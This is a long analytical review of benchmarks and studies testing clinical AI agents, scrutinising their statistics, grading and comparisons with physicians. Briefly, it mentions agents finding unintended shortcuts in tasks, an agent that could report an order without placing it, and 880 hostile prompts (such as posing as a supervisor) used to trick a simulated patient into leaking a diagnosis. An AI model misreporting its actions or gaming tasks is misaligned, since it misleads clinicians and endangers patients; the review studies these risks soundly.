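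The pass@3 score for GPT-5.5 in *PhysicianBench* seems to be miscalculated. The paper cites the 2021 pass@k formula, which gives full credit to any task with at least one success in three runs, so the score for 100 tasks must be a whole-number percentage. The reported 57.4% fits a different formula, $1-(1-c/n)^3$, if GPT-5.5 solved 28 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none. The correct pass@3 would then be 62%. The reported pass^k score of 28% matches the τ-bench definition, although the paper gives a different formula, $(c/n)^k$.

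If every run had an independent 46.3% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 10% of tasks. It did so on 28% because it could do some tasks reliably and others almost never. A hospital could therefore allow the agent only the tasks it completes every time. The hospital would have to run each task repeatedly to find them, since GPT-5.5 failed at least once on 34 of the 62 tasks it could solve.

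### How errors build up over 27 tool calls

Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail. If each call is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any error fails the task, then the chance of completing a task with $n$ calls is $p^n$. The table shows this chance for 27 calls, the average for a *PhysicianBench* task, and for 42 calls, GPT-5.5's average.

| Reliability of each call | All 27 calls correct | All 42 calls correct |
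|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 12% |
| 97% | 44% | 28% |
| 99% | 76% | 66% |
| 99.6% | 90% | 85% |

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent that is right 97% of the time on each call finishes fewer than half of its 27-call tasks. Judging an agent by the accuracy of its individual calls can therefore be misleading. But this model also implies that more calls mean less success, which doesn't match how agents actually fail. GPT-5.5 made more than twice as many calls as Claude Opus 4.7 and completed far more tasks, while Kimi-K2.6 made about as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed 17% of tasks.

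One reason is that an agent can recover from many errors. A search with the wrong code does little harm if the agent notices the empty result and tries another code. Many searches in the adrenal case returned nothing, but the agent still found the note with the diagnosis. Extra calls of this kind can make success more likely.

Errors also aren't independent. After the agent misread that diagnosis, it chose the wrong drug and wrote the wrong plan, so one mistake made it fail several checkpoints. Counting incorrect calls also misses omissions, since an agent that never places a needed referral may have made every call correctly.

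The kind of step can matter as much as the number of steps. In MedAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored 100% on tasks with one step, 82% on tasks with two, and 23% on tasks with three or more, a steeper fall than constant reliability per step would produce. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82%, 46% and 63% on the same groups, doing better on the longest tasks than on those with two steps.

### Vague requests and patients' answers

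Both Stanford benchmarks spell out what the agent should do, but a doctor in the middle of a conversation is more likely to say "and the kidneys?" or "given all this, what next?" *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which tests agents on such requests in 324 four-turn conversations based on MIMIC-IV patients. The agent can search the record, write to it or question the patient, whose answers the researchers fixed in advance so that every model receives the same ones.

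An LLM judge scores each turn on several criteria, such as whether the reported values are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 met at least 60% of the criteria in 67.7% of its English turns, but did so in all four turns in only 23.5% of conversations. With a threshold of 75% of the criteria, the figures fell to 52.5% of turns and 8.0% of conversations. Here, the conversation rates are close to what they would be if success on each turn were independent (21% and 7.6%).

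Vague wording had a modest effect. Du and colleagues reran eight of the models with every request spelled out and found that vagueness had lowered scores by 2 to 5 points on average, depending on its type. Phrases like "given all this", which refer to everything that came before, lowered scores the most.

Scores were 26.4 points lower on turns that required asking the patient questions than on turns that used only the record. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that communicating with patients is a separate weakness. But the simplest tasks, looking up a single fact, use only the record, so easier tasks may explain part of the gap.

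Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in Chinese than in English, passing 22.5% of conversations at the 60% bar compared with 11.1%. This was partly because in English it sometimes skipped searches that it made in Chinese. A hospital should therefore validate an agent in the language its staff use.

The models scored 76.1% on average on turns that required a change to the record. This score isn't comparable with the results for orders in *PhysicianBench*, because the judge here receives the agent's answer and not the state of the record afterward. An agent that reported an order without placing it might still pass.

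### Results for newer models

All the scores so far come from models that newer ones have replaced. In June 2026, the newest model on the public leaderboard for *PhysicianBench* was GPT-5.5. The best evidence on later models comes from *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks from Microsoft Research. The agent works at a command line with raw files, such as CT scans, pathology slides and large tables from health records. It places no orders, so the benchmark tests analysis more than clinical action.

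The first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, had a success rate of about 42%. The same model scored 35% in GitHub's Copilot software, which can hand parts of a task to other models, so the score depends on the whole agent and not just the model.

The October revision has 75 tasks. Six agents attempted each task once.

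| Agent's model | All 75 tasks | CT scans (10 tasks) | Finding errors in record data (8 tasks) | Calculations from records (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 30% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | 20% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 30% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

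The rise from 42% to 57% doesn't measure progress, because the two versions contain different tasks. Progress is measurable within the October version, where Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 tasks and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, completed 24. Given gains of that size, the 46% from *PhysicianBench* is probably too low for the best current agents, though nobody can convert a score on one benchmark into a score on the other. The October results can't show whether newer models are more consistent, because each agent had only one attempt per task.

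Agents still have difficulty finding errors in record data. In the June version, they had to search eight tables with more than 800,000 rows for errors that the researchers had planted, such as impossible measurements. They did much better when the instruction named the table and described the error, so a large part of the difficulty was knowing where to look. They also did worse when they had to find every type of error in one run than when each run covered one type.

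The steep losses that Klang and colleagues measured with large batches may not apply to the newest models. In October, Liu and colleagues gave models the same 51 calculation questions twice, once divided among five tasks and once all together. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly when the questions were divided and only 27 when they were together. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways, and GPT-6 Astra answered 47 correctly when they were divided and 50 when they were together. Each result comes from a single attempt.

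### A missing detail and a dangerous order

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense because a potassium order with the right drug and the wrong dose can still harm the patient. But it can make a capable agent look weak. GPT-6 Astra answered 97 of 102 questions correctly across those two sets of calculation questions but passed only two of the six tasks. *PhysicianBench* averages 6.7 checkpoints per task, so an agent that passed 89% of checkpoints would complete only about 46% of tasks if its failures were independent.

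It also gives the same score to errors with very different consequences. An agent fails the task whether it leaves a follow-up date out of an otherwise excellent plan or recommends fludrocortisone for the woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency. Most of the reasoning failures that the researchers examined were omissions or near misses, so GPT-5.5's score of 46% does not mean that it would endanger more than half its patients, and the score does not measure how many it would endanger.

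Partial credit has the opposite flaw, because a turn in PhysAssistBench can pass at the 60% bar even if it misses the criterion that matters for safety. A hospital would learn more from separate figures for completed tasks and for runs with a potentially harmful error. The Charité study reported both. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a sandbox test of agents that talk to patients and handle their appointments and prescriptions, also scores clinical safety separately from task completion.

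### More than one sound answer

Each task in *PhysicianBench* has a reference answer based on one specialist's reply, but two good specialists can give different advice about the same patient. The reviewing physicians, most of them internists, checked that the task matched the reply and made medical sense. They did not work out their own answers, so the review was unlikely to reveal every reasonable alternative.

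The adrenal case may contain an example. Its cardiology checkpoint requires a new referral in the record, and the researchers say the agent named an urgent referral in its plan but did not place it. However, the part of the plan they print recommends cardiology only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Some doctors would consider that reasonable, and an agent following that plan would be right not to place the referral yet.

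Liu and colleagues look for such problems by running several agents on a new task and reading the logs. They redesign the task if more than one solution is reasonable or if an agent has found an unintended shortcut. They also discard tasks that every agent solves easily. Removing easy tasks makes the benchmark better at ranking agents but lowers the scores, so a success rate of 57% does not estimate how often an agent would succeed in a typical day's work.

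An agent can also reach an accepted answer after a poor investigation. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* logs every search, calculation and policy lookup, and grades the investigation as well as the verdict. The most accurate of 16 agents gave the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. When Scale Labs counted only right verdicts supported by a sound investigation, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points across the agents, and their ranking changed.

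### Judges that make mistakes

Du and colleagues compared their LLM judge with trained annotators on 3,864 criteria, and the two agreed 95.4% of the time. A conversation has about 18 criteria, so if disagreements were independent, the judge and the annotators would agree on every criterion in only about 43% of conversations. Many disagreements wouldn't change whether a conversation passes, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. Still, small differences between models' scores could easily come from the judge's errors. The comparison used only GLM-5's answers, and the judge may be more or less accurate with other models.

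The *PhysicianBench* paper gives no such figure for its own judge. This is a serious gap because scoring is all-or-nothing. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of good answers, a perfect agent would pass all four judged checkpoints in the adrenal task only 81% of the time. An overly lenient judge would raise scores instead, so the direction of the error is unknown.

### Records and tasks that a model has seen before

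A model trained on a benchmark's cases may recall an answer instead of working it out. PhysAssistBench and parts of HealthAgentBench use MIMIC data, which many researchers have used and written about for years. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk of cheating during a test by keeping the answers outside the agent's workspace, hiding the names of the datasets and turning off web browsing, but these measures don't remove what a model learned in training.

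*PhysicianBench* is better protected against this because its records come from Stanford's own database, and the researchers altered the values and rewrote the notes. But they have since published the tasks and grading software, so a model trained later could learn from them, which would make a higher score weaker evidence of skill. A hospital can avoid this by writing a few dozen tasks from its own recent cases and keeping them private. These tasks would also test the agent with the hospital's own codes, drug list and note style, whereas both Stanford benchmarks draw on a single health system.

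A private test would still need a passing standard. *PhysicianBench* has no score for physicians working on the same tasks under the same graders. Physicians would presumably fail some checkpoints too, especially where the rubric requires a detail that a busy specialist would leave out.

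## Agents compared with physicians on full patient cases

An agent's score is easier to interpret when physicians have worked on the same cases with the same tools. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with MIRA, an agent that takes a simulated emergency patient from the first question to admission. MIRA diagnosed more cases correctly than either of two physician groups.

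### How MIRA works through a case

The researchers built 574 cases from the MIMIC-IV records of a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis (148 cases), cholecystitis (129), pulmonary embolism (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

MIRA starts with only the patient's main complaint, such as abdominal pain. It questions a simulated patient by text chat and has 11 tools for retrieving examination findings, ordering blood, urine and microbiology tests, requesting scans, prescribing drugs, finding and scheduling procedures, making a plan and admitting the patient. One more tool, for pancreatic cancer only, looks up earlier test results. The server returns the real result if the Boston hospital ran the requested test in the first 24 hours, and "N/A" if it didn't.

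The tools offer more than 85,000 options, but nearly all are procedures, and a search tool narrows them to ten at a time. There are 246 blood tests, and software restricts many fields to valid options.

MIRA has an executor, GPT-4o, which talks to the patient and calls the tools, and a planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. When GPT-4o calls the planning tool, o1-preview reads the whole conversation and writes out the next steps, including details such as drug doses. GPT-4o is instructed to follow this plan strictly. In a typical appendicitis case, MIRA takes a history, plans, checks the examination findings, orders blood tests and a scan, starts drugs, requests the operation and admits the patient. Both models date from 2024, so a current agent would probably do better.

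### Diagnoses by MIRA and by physicians

MIRA's diagnosis was correct in 88.9% of the 574 cases. Its accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

Two groups of physicians worked on 311 of the cases. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other, meant to resemble the staff of a German emergency department, had four residents, a radiologist and a cancer specialist. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the board-certified physicians and 71.1% for the mixed group.

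Kather, in the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, reports how often only one side was right. Together with the accuracies, this gives the full comparison with the board-certified group:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003), but the evidence for single diseases is much weaker. After correction for testing eight diseases, none of the differences from the board-certified group was significant. Only pancreatitis showed a significant difference from the mixed group.

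Each case went to one physician per group, so each board-certified physician handled about 78 cases. The statistical test treats the cases as independent and ignores differences between physicians, so it can't show how well four other physicians would have done.

MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the board-certified physicians (51.1% of those the hospital had run, compared with 28.3%). In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that an agent that is more accurate because it orders more tests "is just expensive". The researchers replied that the extra tests were cheap blood tests, that MIRA still ordered fewer than the hospital had, and that it did not order more scans than the physicians. This largely answers the objection about cost, but some of MIRA's lead may come from having more results, and the physicians might have narrowed the gap by ordering the same tests.

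The difference in treatment was larger. Among patients whom both sides had diagnosed correctly, MIRA followed guidelines on drugs, fluids and nutrition 81% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the board-certified physicians. Some of the widest gaps were in painkillers. In appendicitis, MIRA's painkiller orders met the guideline in 92% of cases and the physicians' in 24%. However, MIRA's planning prompt includes a reminder to cover painkillers, antibiotics and supportive measures. A physician who knew the guideline but assumed that the ward would handle pain relief would have scored badly. For antibiotics in cholecystitis, the physicians did slightly better (82% against 71%), though that difference could be due to chance.

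### Testing the simulated patient

The simulated patient is a language model that receives the history from a real patient's discharge summary and a list of the patient's usual drugs. Its instructions are to speak like a layperson, answer in one to three sentences and withhold anything the hospital found out later. The comparison would mean little if the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis or changed its story when a doctor rephrased a question. The researchers tested for both problems after a reviewer raised them.

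| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in different words | 622 pairs of answers | 99.4% of pairs agreed |
| Compare the answers with the written history | The same pairs, where the answer had medical content | 99.3% of original and 99.1% of new answers matched |
| Look for a diagnosis revealed too early | 933 conversations | None found |
| Try to trick the patient into revealing it | 880 hostile prompts | None found |

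The hostile prompts included posing as a supervisor and asking the patient to answer in a poem. One physician rated the answers in all four tests, and a language model also rated those in the first two, with very similar results. In 31 of the 933 conversations, the patient mentioned tests from before the visit. The researchers did not count these mentions as leaks because a real patient would know about those tests.

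These results are good evidence that the simulated patient sticks to its written history, but much weaker evidence that it behaves like the real patient, because a written history is incomplete. The instructions Kather prints tell the simulated patient to deny any symptom that its history does not mention. The real patient may have had that symptom without anyone writing it down. Such a false denial would pass every test in the table, because it is consistent and doesn't contradict the record.

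### Prescriptions and the meaning of zero events

A board-certified physician screened MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, allergy conflicts, risky combinations of drugs that affect heart rhythm, or unsafe opioid prescriptions. The physician did find three instances of duplicated treatment. In one, MIRA ordered an anti-nausea drug twice. In another, it correctly started two anticoagulants together for a pulmonary embolism but did not say when to stop one of them.

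The physician also checked each field of the 468 prescriptions for these patients.

| Field | Errors in 468 prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Route, such as oral or intravenous | 15 |
| Dose amount | 11 |
| Dose unit | 8 |
| Frequency | 4 |
| Dosing period | 2 |
| Unit of the period | 1 |
| Written instructions | 1 |

Ferber and colleagues describe this as high accuracy, and each field was correct at least 96% of the time. But the 42 errors affected between 3% and 9% of prescriptions, depending on how many fell on the same prescription. The safety screen could be nearly clean despite eleven wrong doses because it covered only particular dangers.

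Finding no serious interactions in 56 patients doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a share $p$ of all patients would receive a dangerous combination, the chance of seeing none among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 56 patients, this upper limit is 5.2%. A conventional two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 6.4%. At a rate of 5.2%, a hospital that treated 10,000 similar patients could have about 500 serious interactions, and a test of 56 patients would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none.

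| Patients with no event | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the patients are typical and that the reviewing physician catches every error. For some errors, the effective sample is smaller than 56. An agent can make an allergy mistake only with a patient who has an allergy, and a dose is much more likely to be too high for the kidneys if they work poorly. If ten of the 56 patients had poor kidney function, zero errors among those ten would still be consistent with a true error rate of 26% in such patients.

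One reviewer called 56 cases limited for an autonomous agent. In response, the researchers examined the drugs that MIRA had started for other acute problems or symptoms in all 311 comparison patients. They found no severe errors, only a few antibiotics that were probably unnecessary. This adds useful evidence but covers a narrower set of prescriptions. Finding no severe errors in 311 patients is also still consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%.

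### Deciding whom to admit

The Boston hospital had admitted all 574 patients, so an agent that admitted everyone would have made no mistakes about admission. Reviewers asked how MIRA would handle patients who could go home, so the researchers created 80 cases by writing four variants of each of 20 real templates. They defined the correct decision using clinical criteria, including the standard scores sPESI for pulmonary embolism and CURB-65 for pneumonia. A modified MIRA received each patient's data but not the scores.

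| Condition | Needed admission, admitted | Needed admission, sent home | Could go home, sent home | Could go home, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 18 | 0 | 19 | 3 |

MIRA missed no necessary admissions but admitted 9 of the 42 patients who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they take up beds and expose patients to the risks of a hospital stay.

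The main paper gives a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for the share of necessary admissions that MIRA caught. This interval is misleading because it comes from repeatedly resampling the observed cases, and if those cases contain no misses, no resample will either. The exact intervals in Kather start at 83% for pulmonary embolism and 82% for pneumonia, so MIRA could be missing about one necessary admission in six. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if four variants of the same template were unrelated patients.

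### Changing the patient's traits

In the last safety test, the researchers changed one trait of the simulated patient at a time and compared the diagnoses with those from unchanged runs. They used the same 80 patients each time. MIRA was 94% accurate in the unchanged runs.

| Change to the patient | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sex | 84% | −10.0 (−17.5 to −2.5) |
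| Convinced of being healthy | 86% | −7.5 (−15.0 to 0.0) |
| Convinced of having cancer | 88% | −6.2 (−13.8 to 1.2) |
| Speaks only French | 88% | −6.2 (−12.5 to 0.0) |
| Speaks only German | 89% | −5.0 (−12.5 to 2.5) |
| Very anxious | 92% | −1.2 (−7.5 to 5.0) |

Ferber and colleagues conclude that performance was stable, because no difference remained significant after they corrected for six comparisons. For a change in the patient's sex, the correction raised the p-value from 0.021 to 0.129.

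This conclusion is too strong, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. To demonstrate stability, researchers would set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 5 points, and show that the interval excludes any larger drop. None of the six results would pass, since every interval includes a drop of at least 7.5 points.

The results do not establish that the traits harm accuracy, either. All six comparisons share the same baseline, which the researchers ran only once, so a lucky baseline could make every condition look worse. Repeating the baseline runs and testing more patients would help settle this. About 11% of diagnoses switched between right and wrong in these tests. At that rate, a study would need roughly 350 patients per trait for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop when the trait does not lower accuracy.

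### AMIE and care over several visits

MIRA's work ends when it admits the patient, so its results don't show how well an agent adjusts treatment later. Google tested this with a version of AMIE described in *Towards conversational AI for disease management* (Palepu et al., *Nature*, June 2026). One agent talks with the patient. A second, slower agent reads clinical guidelines and drafts a structured plan of tests, treatments and follow-up for the first agent to use in the conversation.

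In the main study, patient actors played 100 scenarios by text chat with AMIE and with 21 primary care physicians. Each scenario covered several visits, so AMIE and the physicians had to revise their plans as test results arrived and the patient responded to treatment. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had written them. They judged AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than the physicians' by more than a set margin. AMIE's treatments and tests were more precise, and its plans followed guidelines more closely.

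The scenarios reflected British clinical guidelines, and AMIE's planning agent reads guidelines before it answers. The study therefore suited AMIE's strengths and is weaker evidence of how it would perform on patients with combinations of diseases that no single guideline covers.

Palepu and colleagues also created RxQA, a multiple-choice test of drug knowledge with questions drawn from American and British drug formularies and checked by pharmacists. AMIE and the physicians both did better when they could look up drug information, and AMIE did better than the physicians on the harder questions. RxQA tests whether an agent knows the right answer, but not whether it would enter that answer correctly in an order, so it would not reveal the kinds of route and dose errors that MIRA made.

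AMIE gives its plans as text and places no orders. Unlike g-AMIE, it gave patients its advice without a physician approving it first. The two *Nature* studies complement each other because MIRA acts in a health record during one visit, while AMIE manages care over several visits without using the record.

### Objections to the comparison with physicians

#### An unfamiliar interface

One reviewer of the MIRA study wrote that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The researchers replied that MIRA and the physicians had the same tools and options. The physicians used a graphical interface designed to resemble commercial record software and had unlimited turns, whereas MIRA had 20.

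Even with the same options, an agent and a physician can still face very different amounts of work. Hospitals usually order blood tests in ready-made panels, but the researchers left panels out to make the task harder for the agent. Physicians therefore had to tick each test separately, while MIRA could write out a list. The original patients had about 36 blood values each.

MIRA recorded 95.2% of patients' regular medications and the board-certified physicians recorded 12.5%, even though writing "continue home medications" counted as a complete list. This gap is the clearest sign that effort affected the results, and the researchers accept that it reflects the physicians' priorities rather than their clinical skill. Those priorities may also partly explain why the physicians ordered blood tests and painkillers less often.

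A reviewer also asked the researchers to survey the physicians about how realistic the simulation was. The researchers declined because too much time had passed for reliable answers, and argued that the physicians had implicitly validated the simulation by completing the cases successfully. But people can complete tasks on software that is nothing like what they normally use, so completing the cases doesn't show that the simulation was realistic.

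#### Eight diagnoses

Every patient in the study had one of eight conditions, while emergency departments also see patients with rare diseases, several acute problems at once or nothing seriously wrong. The researchers replied that the eight conditions are mostly common, that many patients had other illnesses (one was taking 34 drugs) and that neither MIRA nor the physicians received a list of possible answers.

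The case selection is a bigger problem. The study included patients only if their emergency diagnosis corresponded to the final one. This excluded patients whose first doctors had been on the wrong track, the patients a second opinion would help most. The researchers say they did not exclude cases for being ambiguous, and their manual review removed only 26 of 600 cases, all for missing information. But the earlier automatic selection had probably already removed many of the hardest ones.

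The case selection also means that the original doctors had reached a matching diagnosis in every case, whereas the board-certified physicians in the simulation did so in only 78.1%. This difference doesn't show that the original doctors were better, because it reflects how the cases were chosen. But MIRA's lead is over physicians working in a simulation, and the study offers no evidence that MIRA would have improved on the care these patients actually received. The narrow range of diagnoses also helps explain why MIRA's score was so much higher than the 46% that GPT-5.5 achieved on PhysicianBench, where an agent must pass every checkpoint of a longer task.

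#### Tidy simulated speech

Another reviewer called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" because a doctor had written its story afterward in a clear and logical order. In response, the researchers pointed to the tests for leaked diagnoses. They also analyzed 1,344 statements from 80 conversations and found that fewer than half were relevant to the diagnosis and that the relevant ones were generally spread through the conversation. They argued that real histories also depend on the doctor's questions, and that actors like those in the AMIE studies follow scripts too.

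The researchers' strongest reply is that MIRA and the physicians questioned the same simulated patient. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that MIRA would be right 88% of the time with real patients. The comparison could also change if physicians are better than MIRA at making sense of a patient's confused account. The researchers cited the trait tests as evidence that MIRA copes with less cooperative patients, but its accuracy fell in all six. The reviewer eventually accepted the study as strong, while noting that only a trial with real patients could fully remove the limitation of using simulated ones.

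#### Possible training on the cases

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, so it may include some of the MIMIC-IV records. The researchers consider this unlikely because access to the records requires users to complete training and sign an agreement, but they warn that the results may be an upper bound.

Unlike tidy speech, this problem would help only MIRA. A reviewer suggested testing several thousand more cases, especially some from outside MIMIC-IV. The researchers declined, saying their sample was already larger than those in related studies, but this does not address the request for cases from outside the database.

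#### Past care as the standard

The study treats what the Boston hospital did between 2008 and 2019 as the correct answer for diagnoses, tests and procedures. A reviewer asked whether that care had been ideal. A physician checked the diagnoses in 90 cases against the full data and agreed with all of them. For new drugs, the researchers used current guidelines instead of the old records. The hospital's own treatment generally followed those guidelines well for fluids and painkillers but less well for antibiotics.

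This is a good answer for diagnoses and drugs, but tests and procedures are still a problem. A physician who reasonably chose an ultrasound where the hospital had used a CT scan would lose credit for not matching the record. The physician would also receive "N/A" instead of an ultrasound result, and might then miss the diagnosis. The researchers defend "N/A" as safer than having a model invent a result. That is reasonable, but "N/A" gives an advantage to whichever side orders the tests that the hospital ordered.

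## Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

MIRA misdiagnosed 38 of the 311 patients in its comparison with physicians. Its developers can't tell from that count what to repair, because a wrong diagnosis can come from a question MIRA never asked, a test it never ordered or a result it misread. A better interview prompt might get MIRA to ask the missing questions without helping it read results correctly.

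A high completion rate can also hide poor diagnosis and repair of errors. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) gave models half-finished, non-medical tasks that already contained errors, such as a missing tool call. When the error was recent, GPT-4o completed 92% of the tasks but earned only 59% of the points for diagnosing the error and 39% of the points for repairing the plan efficiently. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 95% and earned 79% and 55% of those points, respectively. An agent can finish a task by trial and error, which does little harm when it repeats a search but could be dangerous when it repeats a potassium order.

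### Root errors and downstream errors

Trajectory analysis uses the log of a run to find where it first went wrong. The analyst works through four stages:

1. Label each step by type, such as a search or an order, and judge whether its result was right for the patient.
2. Mark which earlier steps it relied on.
3. Find the wrong steps whose inputs were all right. These are root errors. A wrong step that relied on a wrong input is probably a downstream error.
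4. Replace the root error with the right result, rerun the steps after it and check whether they now come out right.

In a hypothetical case, an agent treats low potassium using the dosing rule from MedAgentBench, which gives 60 mmol for a level of 2.9 mmol/L. An invented ward protocol halves that dose for patients with poor kidney function and requires a repeat blood test within six hours instead of the next morning.

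| Step | Relies on | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the latest potassium | – | Found 2.9 mmol/L | Right |
| 2. Read the latest kidney function | – | Took a normal result from March and missed today's poor one | Root error |
| 3. Order potassium | 1 and 2 | Ordered 60 mmol instead of 30 | Downstream error |
| 4. Schedule the repeat test | 2 | Chose tomorrow morning instead of within six hours | Downstream error |

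Steps 3 and 4 applied the protocol correctly to the kidney result they received, so correcting step 2 should fix both the dose and the timing of the blood test. Correcting only the dose would leave the blood test too late. Counting errors by type gives one search error and two ordering errors, which might lead a developer to start by rewriting the dosing instructions. The failure breakdown in *PhysicianBench* is also a count by type, so it may count one early mistake several times.

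If the agent still orders 60 mmol after receiving today's kidney result, step 3 has its own fault, which the wrong input had hidden. Agents vary from run to run, so the developer should repeat both the original and corrected runs several times. Even then, the developer knows only where the run went wrong, not why. The search tool might list the oldest results first, or the plan might have specified "kidney function" without a date, and these faults need different fixes.

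### Scoring every step automatically

Reading logs by hand is slow. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) describes a system that automates much of the work. It turns a log into a graph of steps and their dependencies. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then scores each step from 1 to 5 using a rubric for its type: planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, running it or writing up the result. When a step scores too low, the system checks the steps it depended on. If any of those also failed, it traces the failure to the one with the lowest score. If none did, it labels the step itself a root cause.

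Guo and colleagues tested AgentEval, which was not built for medicine, on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts rated 987 steps from 150 runs and judged 195 of the steps to be failures.

| What the judge scores | Failing steps found | Root causes identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The final output only | 41% | – |
| Each step separately | 67% | 38% |
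| Each step with its dependencies | 89% | 72% |

The method in the top row scores low partly because it never inspects the earlier steps. The other two rows are a fairer comparison because both used the same judge and rubrics. AgentEval's agreement with the human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.84, and 0.76 on the failing steps. Human annotators agreed with each other about the root cause 81% of the time, so 72% is not far below human agreement.

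Across all 450 test runs, 63% of the failing steps followed from an earlier error. In a four-month pilot, the developers traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to one bug that cut off retrieved policy text. Fixing it lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues also tried the correction test on 30 failing runs, replacing the supposed root error with a correct output. The later steps improved in 26 of them. The same kind of LLM judge scored those steps, so some of the improvement may come from the judge giving higher scores when the context looks better.

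AgentEval would probably be less accurate on clinical tasks. Its test runs averaged four to six steps, while a *PhysicianBench* task takes about 27 tool calls. A third of its wrong attributions involved a root error at least three steps back. Its accuracy at finding root causes fell to 52–61% on public customer service and coding benchmarks. It also attributes a failure to an earlier step whenever one has failed, so it could miss a separate fault in the potassium order.

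### Seeing, updating and acting

WARD, a clinical benchmark from November 2026, tests three abilities separately: recognizing evidence, updating the assessment of the patient and choosing what to do. Ding, Jiang and colleagues built it from the records of 40 patients, 35 of whom had cancer, covering 95 hospital stays (*Seeing Is Not Acting*, 2026).

The researchers marked 240 decision points, such as the arrival of a biopsy result. At each one, a model receives only the information available by that point. In a single response, it lists the relevant evidence, describes the patient's current state, proposes actions and decides whether to investigate further, treat, wait or discharge. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and 20 physicians reviewed and corrected them.

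Ding and colleagues tested 15 models, three of which never produced a response in the required format. They scored the other 12 by F1, which penalizes both missed items and wrong ones.

| Model | Evidence | Patient's state | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 23.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 27.9% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.3% | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
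| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.3% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Median of all 12 | 48.4% | 17.7% | 11.8% |

Performance drops most between recognizing evidence and choosing actions, and most of that drop has already occurred by the time the model assesses the patient's state. Even when a model had identified the relevant evidence, it missed or contradicted 74% to 91% of the conclusions and critical actions linked to that evidence.

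The table somewhat exaggerates the drop. A model names evidence by picking entries from a list, but it writes both its patient description and its actions as free text, which has to match a reference. A comparison with three physicians on 50 of the decision points helps correct for this difference.

| Average F1 | Physicians | Models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 21.6% | 11.9% | 9.7 |
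| Patient's state | 28.2% | 14.7% | 13.4 |
| Next actions | 35.0% | 15.8% | 19.2 |

The physicians also scored low, so strict grading partly explains the models' low scores. But the physicians' lead was twice as large for actions as for linking evidence, which is better evidence than the low scores that the models are weak at choosing actions. WARD can't show whether the models choose wrong actions because they misjudge the patient's state, since each model gives the state and the actions in the same response. Giving the models the correct state and asking only for actions would test this.

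#### Working through a whole case

Ding and colleagues also had four models manage ten surgical cases one tool call at a time, usually with a limit of 40 calls. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end, and raising the limit to 60 calls didn't help. Formatting and connection problems cut short 13 runs, nine by Gemini 3.6 Flash and four by Kimi K3, so the completion rate partly reflects these technical problems.

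Only 11% of the calls advanced the case along the recorded course of care. About half of all calls were valid requests for which the record held no result, so a call that didn't advance the case was not necessarily a mistake. Clinicians reviewed 168 valid calls that made no progress in five failed runs and judged 24 of them clinically reasonable.

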